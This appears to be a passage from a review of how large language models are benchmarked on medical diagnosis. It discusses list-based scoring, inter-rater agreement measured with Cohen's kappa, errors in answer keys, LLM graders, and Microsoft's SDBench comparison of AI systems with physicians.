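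An answer counted as correct if it scored 4 or 5, meaning that at least one of its five diagnoses was exactly right or very close.

| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At the first point, o1 was right for 51 patients and the physicians for 42 and 38. On admission, it was right for two more patients than the better physician. The physicians wrote their lists from the records without seeing the patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called the press release too optimistic because the task was to give a second opinion and no one was making decisions about a patient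 in real time.

### Do long lists earn too much credit?

Allen Li objects that such scores reward a model for listing many diseases. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), which reproduces a comment submitted to *Science*, Li points out that the Bond score gives full marks for the right diagnosis anywhere in the list. The instructions for the conference cases also allowed o1-preview to give a list of any length. On 101 cases that physicians had attempted in an earlier study, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in 66.3% and included it in the first ten in 81.2%. Li attributes the 15-point difference to enumeration.

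The study's own figures for all 143 conferences show a bigger difference, of 26 points, and are hard to reconcile with Li's. If o1-preview's first diagnosis was right in 67 of the 101 cases and in about 75 of the 143, it was right in only about 8 of the other 42, or 19%. Yet the right diagnosis was somewhere in the list for about 30 of those 42. The two top-1 figures probably come from separate gradings or separate runs of the model, which is another reason not to put much weight on their exact values.

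Counting the whole list also raises physicians' scores. In the earlier study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 clinicians worked through 302 conferences. Without help, they put the right diagnosis first in 15.9% of cases and in the first ten in 33.6%. With internet searches and reference works, the figures were 24.3% and 44.5%. Their accuracy roughly doubled when the whole list counted, while o1-preview's rose by about a fifth. Counting only first answers would therefore not have closed the gap between the physicians and the model.

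McDuff and colleagues also tested the effect of list length. Their model, Google's AMIE, always gave ten diagnoses, whereas the clinicians gave a median of six. For each case, they cut AMIE's list to the number of diagnoses the clinician had given. AMIE's accuracy with the shortened lists was 59.4%, practically the same as the 59.1% for its full lists. A shortened list cannot contain more right answers than the full one, so the small increase must come from how the two figures were calculated. The last few entries added almost nothing because, when AMIE's list included the right diagnosis, it was usually near the top.

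This result is for a different model, and o1-preview may have gained more from the later entries in its lists. But longer lists do not guarantee a higher score. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 listed 11.9 diagnoses on average and included the right one in 48% of 100 cases. GPT-4 listed 9.0 on average and included the right one in 64% of 70 cases, though the sets of cases differed.

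In the emergency experiment, everyone could list at most five diagnoses. Li praises that experiment but misstates its main result, saying that o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first for 67.1% of patients at the first assessment. That figure counts all patients for whom the correct diagnosis, or a very close one, appeared anywhere on the list.

### What a differential diagnosis is for

The best reason to give credit for a correct diagnosis lower in the list is that doctors use the whole list. A doctor who sees a patient with sudden chest pain considers a heart attack, a clot in the lungs and a tear in the aorta even if indigestion is more likely, because any of the three can kill within hours and tests can rule them out. If the patient has a torn aorta, a list that ranks it third may save the patient's life, but a top-1 score would count that list as a failure.

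For 18 of the virtual patients, Brodeur and colleagues counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses in the first list. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the physicians. Li cites this result as a sign that the model's lead shrinks when the score depends on focused judgement.

A list of possible diagnoses loses its value if it is too long to act on. Each added disease can lead to another test, with its own cost and false alarms. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020) argues that a useful differential diagnosis must also leave out diseases with little relevance to the patient's symptoms. Three doctors in that study rated whole lists from "poor" to "excellent", and could rate a list "poor" for containing completely unrelated diseases.

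McDuff and colleagues also had specialists rate how appropriate each list was on a five-point scale. AMIE's lists averaged 4.34, compared with 3.74 for unassisted clinicians, so its extra entries were apparently sensible. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), a study from Kenya, also found little irrelevant content in the models' much longer answers. The researchers accept, however, that length may have raised the models' scores for completeness.

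Li's objection is stronger for the five management cases, which produced the study's most quoted comparison, 89% against 34%. The rubric for these cases is mostly a checklist. One question, on investigating unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items, and no item deducts points. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A model that lists every reasonable test can therefore score much higher than a doctor who names only the three that matter most. Nobody has repeated the comparison with answers of equal length, so it is unclear how much of the 55-point difference would remain.

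### Ten diagnoses from every model

Requiring the same number of diagnoses from every model removes differences in list length. CPC-Bench, a test built from the same conferences, requires ten. Its primary paper is *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*. On 377 conferences from 2015 to early 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and in the top ten in 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked it in the top ten in 78%, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 69%.

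The paper compares o3 with the clinicians studied by McDuff and colleagues. With the help of searches, those clinicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 24% of cases and listed it in their top ten in 45%. The top-ten comparison is uneven because the clinicians could stop after three diagnoses and gave a median of seven. This doesn't affect the top-1 comparison, where o3's lead is almost as large (36 percentage points, against 39 for the top ten).

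Counting a model's whole list of diagnoses, rather than only the first, makes more difference when the model has less information. When o3 saw only the images and tables from 356 of the conferences, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 19% and included it anywhere in its list in 40%. Counting the whole list therefore more than doubled its accuracy, but raised it by less than half when o3 read the full case. The choice between top-1 and top-10 will therefore especially affect scores on benchmarks with short or incomplete cases.

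Results for one model can still differ between studies that both accept a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list. Buckley, Crowe and colleagues found the right diagnosis in 70% of Llama 3.1's lists for 70 conferences, while CPC-Bench found it in 58% of the lists for 377 conferences. Two physicians graded the first set and GPT-4.1 graded the second, but the cases also differed, so the 12-point gap cannot be attributed to the graders alone.

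Buckley, Conci and colleagues later tested a system called CaBot on patients whose doctors had been unable to diagnose them. CaBot combines a language model (GPT-5.4 in this test) with a search of the medical literature. The researchers gave it private referral letters for 72 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme, and a genetic counsellor graded its answers in two ways.

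| Reference diagnosis | Patients | Right category of disease | Right diagnosis or gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established by the network's own evaluation | 26 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Suggested from medical records only | 46 | 73.9% | 71.7% |

For the first group, accepting the right category instead of the specific diagnosis raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, or three patients. The kind of reference diagnosis made a bigger difference. CaBot's accuracy in naming the specific diagnosis or gene was 22 points higher when the reference was only a suggestion. These patients may have been easier to diagnose, because an expert could already suggest an answer from their records. Some of the suggestions may also have been wrong, and CaBot may have made the same mistakes.

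### How differentials came to "fail" more than 80% of the time

A scoring rule can also be unusually strict about lists. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 language models and found failure rates for initial differentials that often exceeded 80%. Fierce Healthcare reported on the study in April 2026 in *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, and the trade magazine 24x7 wrote that the models were more than 90% accurate on final diagnoses but fell short in the earlier steps.

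The models worked through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case presents information in stages and asks questions along the way, each with a list of options and an instruction to select all that apply. The models replied in free text. One of nine medical students then identified the options in each reply and compared them with the manual's key. Every model did each case three times, usually with different students grading, and its average scores varied little between runs, which is some evidence that the students graded consistently.

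Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. A fully correct answer includes every right option and no wrong one, so if the key has four diseases and a model lists those four and a fifth, the differential fails. Under the Bond score, the same list would get 5 out of 5 if any of its entries was the patient's actual disease.

Such a rule produces high failure rates even when most individual judgements are right, as with the Polish examination questions that asked for every true statement. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time would fail about 83% of questions if its errors were independent. A question about the final diagnosis presumably has fewer right options, which makes a perfect answer easier.

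The study's other results suggest that many of the failed differentials were partly right. Every model's overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. In a statistical analysis of individual questions, accuracy was only about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. If final diagnoses were 92% correct, differentials would have been about 71% correct by the same measure. That is compatible with a failure rate above 80% only if the accuracy measure gave credit for partly correct answers.

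Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on a single answer. The failure rate cannot establish this, because it doesn't distinguish lists that are too short from lists that are too long. The models might also have done better if the researchers had turned on optional reasoning settings. On the other hand, the cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

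The study also introduces a summary score, PrIME-LLM, which is meant to reward models that do well at every stage. The researchers plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and other questions) on the five spokes of a chart and join the points. The score is the area of this shape divided by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as

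score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

PrIME-LLM multiplies accuracies together, which spreads the models' scores out. A model with 90% accuracy in every area scores 0.81, and one with 80% scores 0.64. The study reports 0.78 for Grok 4 and 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The wider spread adds little information, since the models' order by PrIME-LLM was almost the same as by plain accuracy (Spearman's correlation was 0.98).

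A model with more even accuracy across areas doesn't always score higher, either. A model with 100% in three neighbouring areas and 50% in the other two also averages 80%, but scores 0.65, slightly more than the model with 80% everywhere. If the two weak areas are not next to each other on the chart, the same accuracies give 0.60. The score therefore depends partly on the order in which the researchers placed the areas around the chart.

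No doctors answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. Without that comparison, a failure rate of 80% is hard to interpret. Experienced physicians often disagree about which diseases belong in a differential, and many might also fail to reproduce the manual's list exactly.

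## What do human annotators add, and how well do they agree?

In a test of diagnosis, clinicians can check that each case contains enough information to solve it, decide on the reference diagnosis, and grade the models' answers. Careful grading cannot make up for mistakes in the first two tasks. For example, a model may miss a diagnosis because the case leaves out the decisive test result.

### From hospital record to grade

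In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had physicians do all three jobs. The study tested seven versions of DeepSeek and GPT models on hospital records from January 2025.

Ten Chinese hospitals sent 200 records. Clinicians removed 12 under rules that excluded, for example, cases whose diagnosis depended on looking at a scan or on lab results that arrived after admission. The researchers then drew 50 records from 14 specialties, and two specialists independently checked each admission note. They found that 47 notes were sound and three were too ambiguous for an accurate diagnosis.

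The same specialists reviewed the hospital's admission diagnosis. They saw nothing from later in the patient's stay, so hindsight could not influence them. They corrected a diagnosis only if both independently found the same error and agreed on the right answer. A senior physician decided disputed cases. The checked diagnosis became the reference.

The grading procedure guards against several kinds of bias:

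1. Written criteria fix what each grade means. An answer earned two points if it matched the reference or was an accepted equivalent, one point if it was partly right (such as "diabetes mellitus" without the type), and otherwise none.
2. Graders do not know which model wrote an answer. The researchers converted all answers to plain text and labelled them with codes such as "Model A".
3. The answers to each case come in random order, so no model always gains or suffers from its position.
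4. Two clinicians from the relevant specialty grade every answer without seeing each other's grades.
5. A third, more senior clinician helps them settle disagreements after a search of the medical literature.

Cohen's kappa for the diagnoses was 0.90, which is very high. This shows that the specialists applied the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria were sensible. For example, the paper counts "acute anaphylaxis" as partly correct for a patient with acute urticaria (hives) because it considers the term too broad, but anaphylaxis is a different and potentially fatal allergic reaction.

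The criteria also had a large effect on measured accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o earned full marks on 30 of the 47 cases (64%). The standard GPT-4o, used through Microsoft's Copilot, came last with 21 (45%), but only three of its answers scored zero. If partly correct answers counted as correct, its accuracy would be 94%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often simply because most answers are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

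κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree. The expected share, p_e, is how often they would agree if each accepted the same proportion of answers as before but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they split on 10. Their raw agreement is 90%. If each accepts five of the ten disputed answers, each accepts 90 in total. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 82%. Kappa is then

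κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

Now suppose that only about half the answers are right. Both physicians accept 45, both reject 45, and they again split on 10. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.80. When nearly all answers are right, chance alone would produce few disagreements, so even a few actual ones lower kappa sharply.

A low kappa of this kind is still informative. In the example with 85 joint acceptances, both physicians rejected only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected. They agree well on overall accuracy but poorly on which answers are wrong. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting agreement separately for each grade. By its formulas, agreement in this example is 94% for acceptances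 and 50% for rejections.

The researchers' own data come from two examiners who judged whether 60 dogs' left eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians rated whether a model had labelled health questions reasonably. They gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because they rated almost every label favourably.

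An adjusted version of kappa, 2p_o − 1, removes the effect and gives 0.80 in both examples above. But it only rescales raw agreement, so it does not show the poor agreement on wrong answers.

### How far do physicians differ?

Most studies find less agreement than Yang and colleagues did. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded the same short answers to 200 examination-style questions, without discussing or practising the task together. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians graded answers to questions about hospital records without knowing which model had written each answer.

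*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts in English and French. Two general practitioners scored five models' answers to 180 invented or adapted cases in both languages. They gave up to three points for the final diagnosis and up to 15 for the reasoning, including one for considering relevant alternatives.

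| Study | What the physicians judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Diagnoses from admission notes | 0.90 |
| Bazoge and colleagues | Final diagnosis | 0.61 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Short answers to examination-style questions | 0.61 |
| *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* | Answers about hospital records | 0.57 |
| Bazoge and colleagues | Whether the answer considered relevant alternatives | 0.12 |

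The agreement values are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different scales and the proportion of right answers varied. Some studies also used versions of kappa designed for more than two graders or for scales on which close ratings count as partial agreement. Yang and colleagues had specialists grade cases from their own field, which probably raised agreement. Only three of their 50 records concerned a rare disease, and physicians might agree less on unfamiliar diagnoses.

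The figures from Bazoge and colleagues also show that high accuracy can lower kappa. OpenAI's o3 got full marks for the final diagnosis in about 86% of gradings, but kappa was only 0.38 in English and 0.32 in French. The much weaker BioMistral-7B got full marks in 21–26% of gradings, and kappa was about 0.9. Graders can therefore appear less reliable just because the models have improved.

The physicians agreed very little on alternative diagnoses, and high accuracy does not explain this. DeepSeek-R1 earned the point for alternative diagnoses in 65% of gradings in English and 57% in French, yet kappa was only 0.05 and 0.10. These figures imply that the physicians agreed on at most about 57% of its answers, little better than a coin toss. Bazoge and colleagues consider a single point too crude for this judgement. Some models dismissed every alternative in a phrase, such as "no fever, so no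 meningitis", while others listed each disease and ruled it out.

Four of the five models scored higher in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points out of 18. Averaging over 180 cases can reveal such a small difference even if single grades are unreliable, provided the grading errors are similar in both languages. But the errors may have differed, since the same two physicians had a kappa of 0.26 in English and 0.73 in French for GPT-4 Turbo's final diagnoses.

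Agreement also depends on how much interpretation a criterion requires. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared each physician's grades with the combined verdict of two others. The mean kappa was 0.81, but kappa fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 when physicians judged whether an answer had applied the medical evidence properly to the patient.

### Why do physicians disagree?

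The largest analysis found little sign that physicians disagree because some are stricter than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, met given criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

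Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous as when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty, where even a complete question has no settled answer, made no difference. This suggests that checking cases for missing information would also make the grading more consistent. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause, so the improvement might be small.

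### Comparing a model with a panel

If physicians disagree, a model's accuracy depends on whose diagnosis is the reference. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing one physician's diagnosis as the reference. Seven resident physicians read 360 acted-out dialogues between a doctor and a patient, and each gave three diagnoses per dialogue. A language model played the doctor in half of the dialogues. Several models then diagnosed the same dialogues.

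Their main measures are ratios. For recall, two lists agree on a dialogue if they share at least one diagnosis. In its stricter form, the relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics (RRAD) is

RRAD = (average agreement between the model and each physician) / (average agreement between two physicians).

If a model agreed with the average physician on 58% of dialogues and two physicians agreed with each other on 50%, RRAD would be 1.16, which is the score of DeepSeek-V3, the best model in the study. Llama-405B scored 0.92. RPAD, the corresponding measure for precision, compares every entry in one list with every entry in the other and finds the share of pairs that match. Both measures also have a lenient form, which divides the model's highest agreement with any physician by the lowest agreement between two physicians.

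Kopanichuk and colleagues also found that a physician's agreement with other physicians varied more from one to another than a model's did, sometimes several times more. They conclude that a score based on a single expert is unreliable.

That conclusion is sound, but a model can have a ratio above 1 without being more accurate than the physicians. Suppose four of seven physicians diagnose gastritis, two diagnose an ulcer and one diagnoses gallstones. Of the 21 possible pairs of physicians, seven agree (33%). A model that answers "gastritis" agrees with four of the seven physicians (57%), which gives a ratio of 1.7 even if the patient has gallstones. A model therefore scores well by giving the most popular diagnosis. In the half of the dialogues without a language model, the person playing the patient knew the disease, so researchers could use those cases to check whether popular diagnoses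 were also right.

To calculate agreement, the researchers trained a program to tell whether two free-text diagnoses matched. It combines 17 signals, including yes-or-no verdicts from five language models, ICD codes, embeddings and shared words. They trained it on 4,833 pairs that three medical experts had labelled by vote and tested it on another 1,469, where it was 98% accurate.

Accuracy, like raw agreement, can be misleadingly high when most pairs are not matches. The program was 98% accurate, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90, so about a tenth of the matches it reported were false and it missed about a tenth of the real ones. Together, the three figures imply that only about one pair in ten was a real match, so a program that rejected every pair would have been about 89% accurate. The researchers had also chosen the five language models by their results on the test pairs,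 which may have raised the score slightly.

The experts used generous criteria, counting two diagnoses as a match if one was more specific than the other or named a laboratory sign of it. One of the paper's examples of a match is "pelvic inflammatory disease" with "interstitial cystitis", which affect different organs. The prompts were originally in Russian, so this may be a translation error.

### Physicians check a benchmark's own answers

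Errors in reference answers, which were common in *ClinicalBench*, also affect widely used tests. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a case report and calculates a medical risk score. To produce the answer key, GPT-4 extracted the facts from each report and a program calculated the score. MedCalc-Bench does not test diagnosis, but test designers could use the same process to produce answer keys for diagnoses.

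Ye and colleagues first had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the 1,047 test answers, and it flagged 279 (26.6%). They then had Gemini recalculate the scores without seeing the original answers, and 286 of the originals (27.3%) were either too far from the new result or impossible to calculate from the case. The similar totals only weakly confirm each other, because both checks used the same model.

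Three physicians provided a more independent check by working through 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed most, with one physician per case. Their results matched the original answer in 10 cases and Gemini's in 37. Because these were the most disputed cases, the 80% mismatch with the original answers does not apply to the whole key. Ye and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the original key was wrong, even assuming that every answer Gemini had not flagged was right, so a model that made no mistakes would score only about 80%.

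The researchers also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and one on Gemini's. On 887 test cases graded against Gemini's answers, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. Changing the training answers raised the score by nearly 9 points, but the experiment didn't measure how much regrading the same responses would change it. Part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's conventions, since Gemini supplied both the second copy's training answers and the test key.

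### Time, expertise and blinding

Expert grading takes a lot of time. Nine of the physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues each had 1,000 questions with five answers per question. At half a minute per answer, that is about 42 hours of work for each physician. Tired graders may miss errors or become less consistent. Random order does not remove these mistakes, but it spreads them across the models, which makes the comparison fairer.

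Ye and colleagues saved time by sending physicians only the cases in which two automated answers differed, so the physicians never saw errors that both answers shared. Another way to save time is to have only one physician grade each answer, as Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*. Nine physicians divided 212 answers to everyday health questions among them and rated about 76% as accurate. Without a second grade for each answer, nobody can tell how much that figure depends on which physician graded which answer.

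Physicians may also have to grade answers outside their field. Philipp and colleagues let their physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge. The median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Judging by the author list, eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the questions came from flashcards for a general medical examination. A majority verdict on a hard question may therefore rest on fewer and less expert votes.

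It is unclear how much specialist knowledge changes the grades. Mingole and colleagues suspect that the internists on their panel judged internal medicine more strictly because they knew it best. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of grading within one's own specialty, but their test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

Medical students cost less and are easier to recruit than physicians. Rao and colleagues had them compare answers with a fixed list of options, which takes less judgement than deciding whether two diagnoses would lead to different treatment. In a second experiment by Mingole and colleagues, four of the seven people who chose the more clinically appropriate of two answers were students. The most lenient physician in *ClinicalBench* was the trainee, but one trainee is too few to tell whether inexperience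 was the reason.

A grader who knows which model wrote an answer may expect it to be good or bad. Removing names and formatting helps, although a long answer or a characteristic style can still reveal the model. Brodeur and colleagues reduced every answer for the emergency cases to a plain list of diseases, which hides more clues but prevents graders from judging the reasoning. Bazoge and colleagues hid each physician's scores from the other but do not report hiding the models' names.

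### What is the "ground truth"?

The reference diagnosis, which researchers often call the "ground truth", is sometimes close to an established fact, for example when a genetic test identifies the disease. But even a biopsy needs interpretation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses agreed in 75.3% of cases, but in only 48% of those with borderline abnormal cells.

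When experts disagree, the reference is often a majority opinion. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. They gave the same answer to 65.2% of the questions. A third expert settled another 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%, nearly all because both experts had declined to answer. Excluding such questions makes the reference more reliable but can make the test easier than real practice. Reporting accuracy separately for the questions the first two experts agreed on and those the third expert settled would show how much a score depends on the disputed ones.

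Sometimes more than one answer is defensible. The physicians in the study by Ye and colleagues found case reports that covered weeks of illness and questions that did not specify which day's score to calculate. Official guidance on converting methadone doses had also changed, so the right result depended on the version used. A diagnosis can similarly change between a patient's first visit and the final test result.

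The original diagnosis may also have been wrong. Yang and colleagues withheld later information from their specialists, so the reference was the best conclusion a doctor could draw on admission. This is fair to a model that sees only the admission note, but it can penalise an answer that later turns out to be right. In one case, the reference was "right benign ovarian tumor" and a model answered "right ovarian mature cystic teratoma", a specific kind of benign tumour. The answer lost a point because it was more specific than the evidence supported. If surgery later revealed a teratoma, the model's answer was more accurate than the reference.

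Across the seven models, 44 of the 329 diagnoses lost a point for this kind of overconfidence. Brodeur and colleagues made the opposite choice in their emergency experiment, basing the reference on later information too. That rule gives full credit to a lucky guess and none to a sensible diagnosis that later tests disproved.

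## Can another language model do the grading?

An LLM judge can match "heart attack" to myocardial infarction without a synonym list and grade thousands of answers in a few hours. In several published comparisons, judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. But a judge that agrees with physicians on most answers can still be consistently too strict or too lenient.

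### A yes-or-no question

The simplest method is to give a language model two diagnoses and ask whether they match. McDuff and colleagues graded differential diagnoses this way with Med-PaLM 2, Google's 2023 medical model. They gave it the predicted and true diagnoses and asked it to answer "y" or "n" to whether the prediction was correct. Repeating the question for each entry in a list shows where the correct diagnosis first appears, which is all that is needed to calculate top-k accuracy.

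Cohen's kappa between Med-PaLM 2 and human raters was 0.631, close to the 0.61 between the two general practitioners in the study by Bazoge and colleagues. Med-PaLM 2 is now several generations old, so its result is a poor guide to how well current models grade.

The prompt also doesn't define "correct". For example, it doesn't specify how to grade an answer that names infective endocarditis but not the bacterium. The judge may accept such an answer for one patient and reject a similar one for the next, and it outputs only "y" or "n", with no reason for a researcher to check.

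Some judges decide which diagnoses to grade as well as whether two names match. Researchers compared models from six companies on 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, using the diagnosis codes in each patient's record as the reference. These codes can include conditions that nobody could work out from the information the model received, so the judge first excluded any diagnosis that could not be inferred from the data. It then marked the rest as hits or misses.

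The judge's decision about which diagnoses could be inferred changes the measured accuracy. If a record has ten diagnoses and a model names five, its hit rate is 50%. If the judge decides that two of the five missed diagnoses could not be inferred, the rate rises to five out of eight, or 62.5%. A judge that has already read the answer may also be more likely to exclude a diagnosis that the model missed, and different models may then be scored on different sets of diagnoses. The judge would avoid both problems by deciding once for each case, before reading any answers, which diagnoses to count.

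### Scoring against written criteria

On LiveMedBench, the judge grades each answer by a rubric written for that case. Yan and colleagues found that these rubric grades matched physicians' grades much more closely than a single judge's overall verdicts did. One likely reason is that "Does the answer advise an urgent scan?" leaves less to interpretation than "How good is this answer?"

Criteria for individual cases have drawbacks, however. Yan and colleagues derived theirs from a physician's reply to the patient, so good advice that the physician did not think of may earn no credit. Writing criteria by hand for every case also takes a lot of work.

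A general rubric avoids that work by using the same levels for every case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, Microsoft's test of sequential diagnosis, which uses such a rubric. The judge gives each final diagnosis a score from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counts as correct.

| Score | How the answer compares with the reference diagnosis | Result |
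|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same disease, or a more specific version of it without wrong or unrelated additions | Correct |
| 4 | Right core disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, and treatment would stay largely the same | Correct |
| 3 | Right general category, but with a major error in the cause, site or another important detail, or with an unrelated diagnosis added | Wrong |
| 2 | Only superficially similar, such as another disease in the same category | Wrong |
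| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Wrong |

This rubric lowers the score for adding an unrelated diagnosis, so a model cannot gain by naming many diseases. The Bond score, by contrast, gives full marks for the right diagnosis anywhere in a list.

The line between 3 and 4 depends on treatment, but judges can still disagree about where an answer falls. Nori and colleagues say that "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus" can lead to identical treatment. A stricter judge might give the shorter answer a 3 for leaving out the bacterium, and it would then count as wrong.

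### Microsoft's test of sequential diagnosis

SDBench uses 304 clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The person or model making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a final diagnosis. Most other benchmarks built from these conferences supply the whole case at once.

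A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as a "gatekeeper". It has the full case, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. An order for "blood work" is too vague, but an order for a complete blood count gets a result. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the published case did not include a test. That reply was a clue that the test was irrelevant, so the researchers had the gatekeeper make up a realistic result instead.

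Invented results could also give away the diagnosis, since the gatekeeper knows it. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. After discussing those eight, the physicians decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

The judge is OpenAI's o3, which is given the whole case along with the rubric. To check it, Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses, 56 from the most accurate AI system and 56 from physicians who had taken the test. Kappa between the judge and Microsoft's physicians was 0.70 for the AI system's answers and 0.87 for the test takers' answers. They disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those Microsoft's physicians thought the judge was too strict.

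The lower kappa does not mean the judge was much worse at grading the AI system. If each answer had one physician verdict, only one split of the five disagreements is consistent with both kappas.

| Who made the diagnoses | Judge and physicians agreed | Judge accepted | Physicians accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 53 of 56 | 49 or 50 | 51 or 52 | 0.70 |
| Physicians | 54 of 56 | 8 or 9 | 9 or 10 | 0.87 |

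There was only one more disagreement about the AI system's answers. Kappa fell so much partly because about 90% of those answers were right.

The judge had little effect on the comparison between the AI system and the physicians being tested, whose accuracy differed by about 70 percentage points. By the same calculation, using physicians' grades instead of the judge's would have raised the AI system's accuracy by 2 to 5 points on these 56 cases, and the tested physicians' accuracy by at most 4 points.

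### Was the comparison with physicians fair?

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles, including a doctor who ranks the possible diagnoses, one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. SDBench adds up the price of every test and visit, so a system that orders every possible scan may be accurate but will have a high total cost. All the versions of MAI-DxO in the table use o3.

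| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models attempted all 304 cases, but the physicians attempted only the 56 newest, from 2024 and 2025, which Nori and colleagues had kept hidden from the developers until they had finished the system. The AI systems did about as well on these 56 as on the other 248, or slightly better. The judge accepted 49 or 50 of the best system's 56 diagnoses (88–89%), compared with 85.5% on all 304, so the difference in case sets did not favour the models.

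Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so contamination is unlikely to explain the high scores. But with so few cases, a drop of several points on new cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

The conditions the physicians worked under are a stronger reason for caution. The 21 participants, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone, without search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because a search might have turned up the published case. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The best-performing physician got 41% of diagnoses right.

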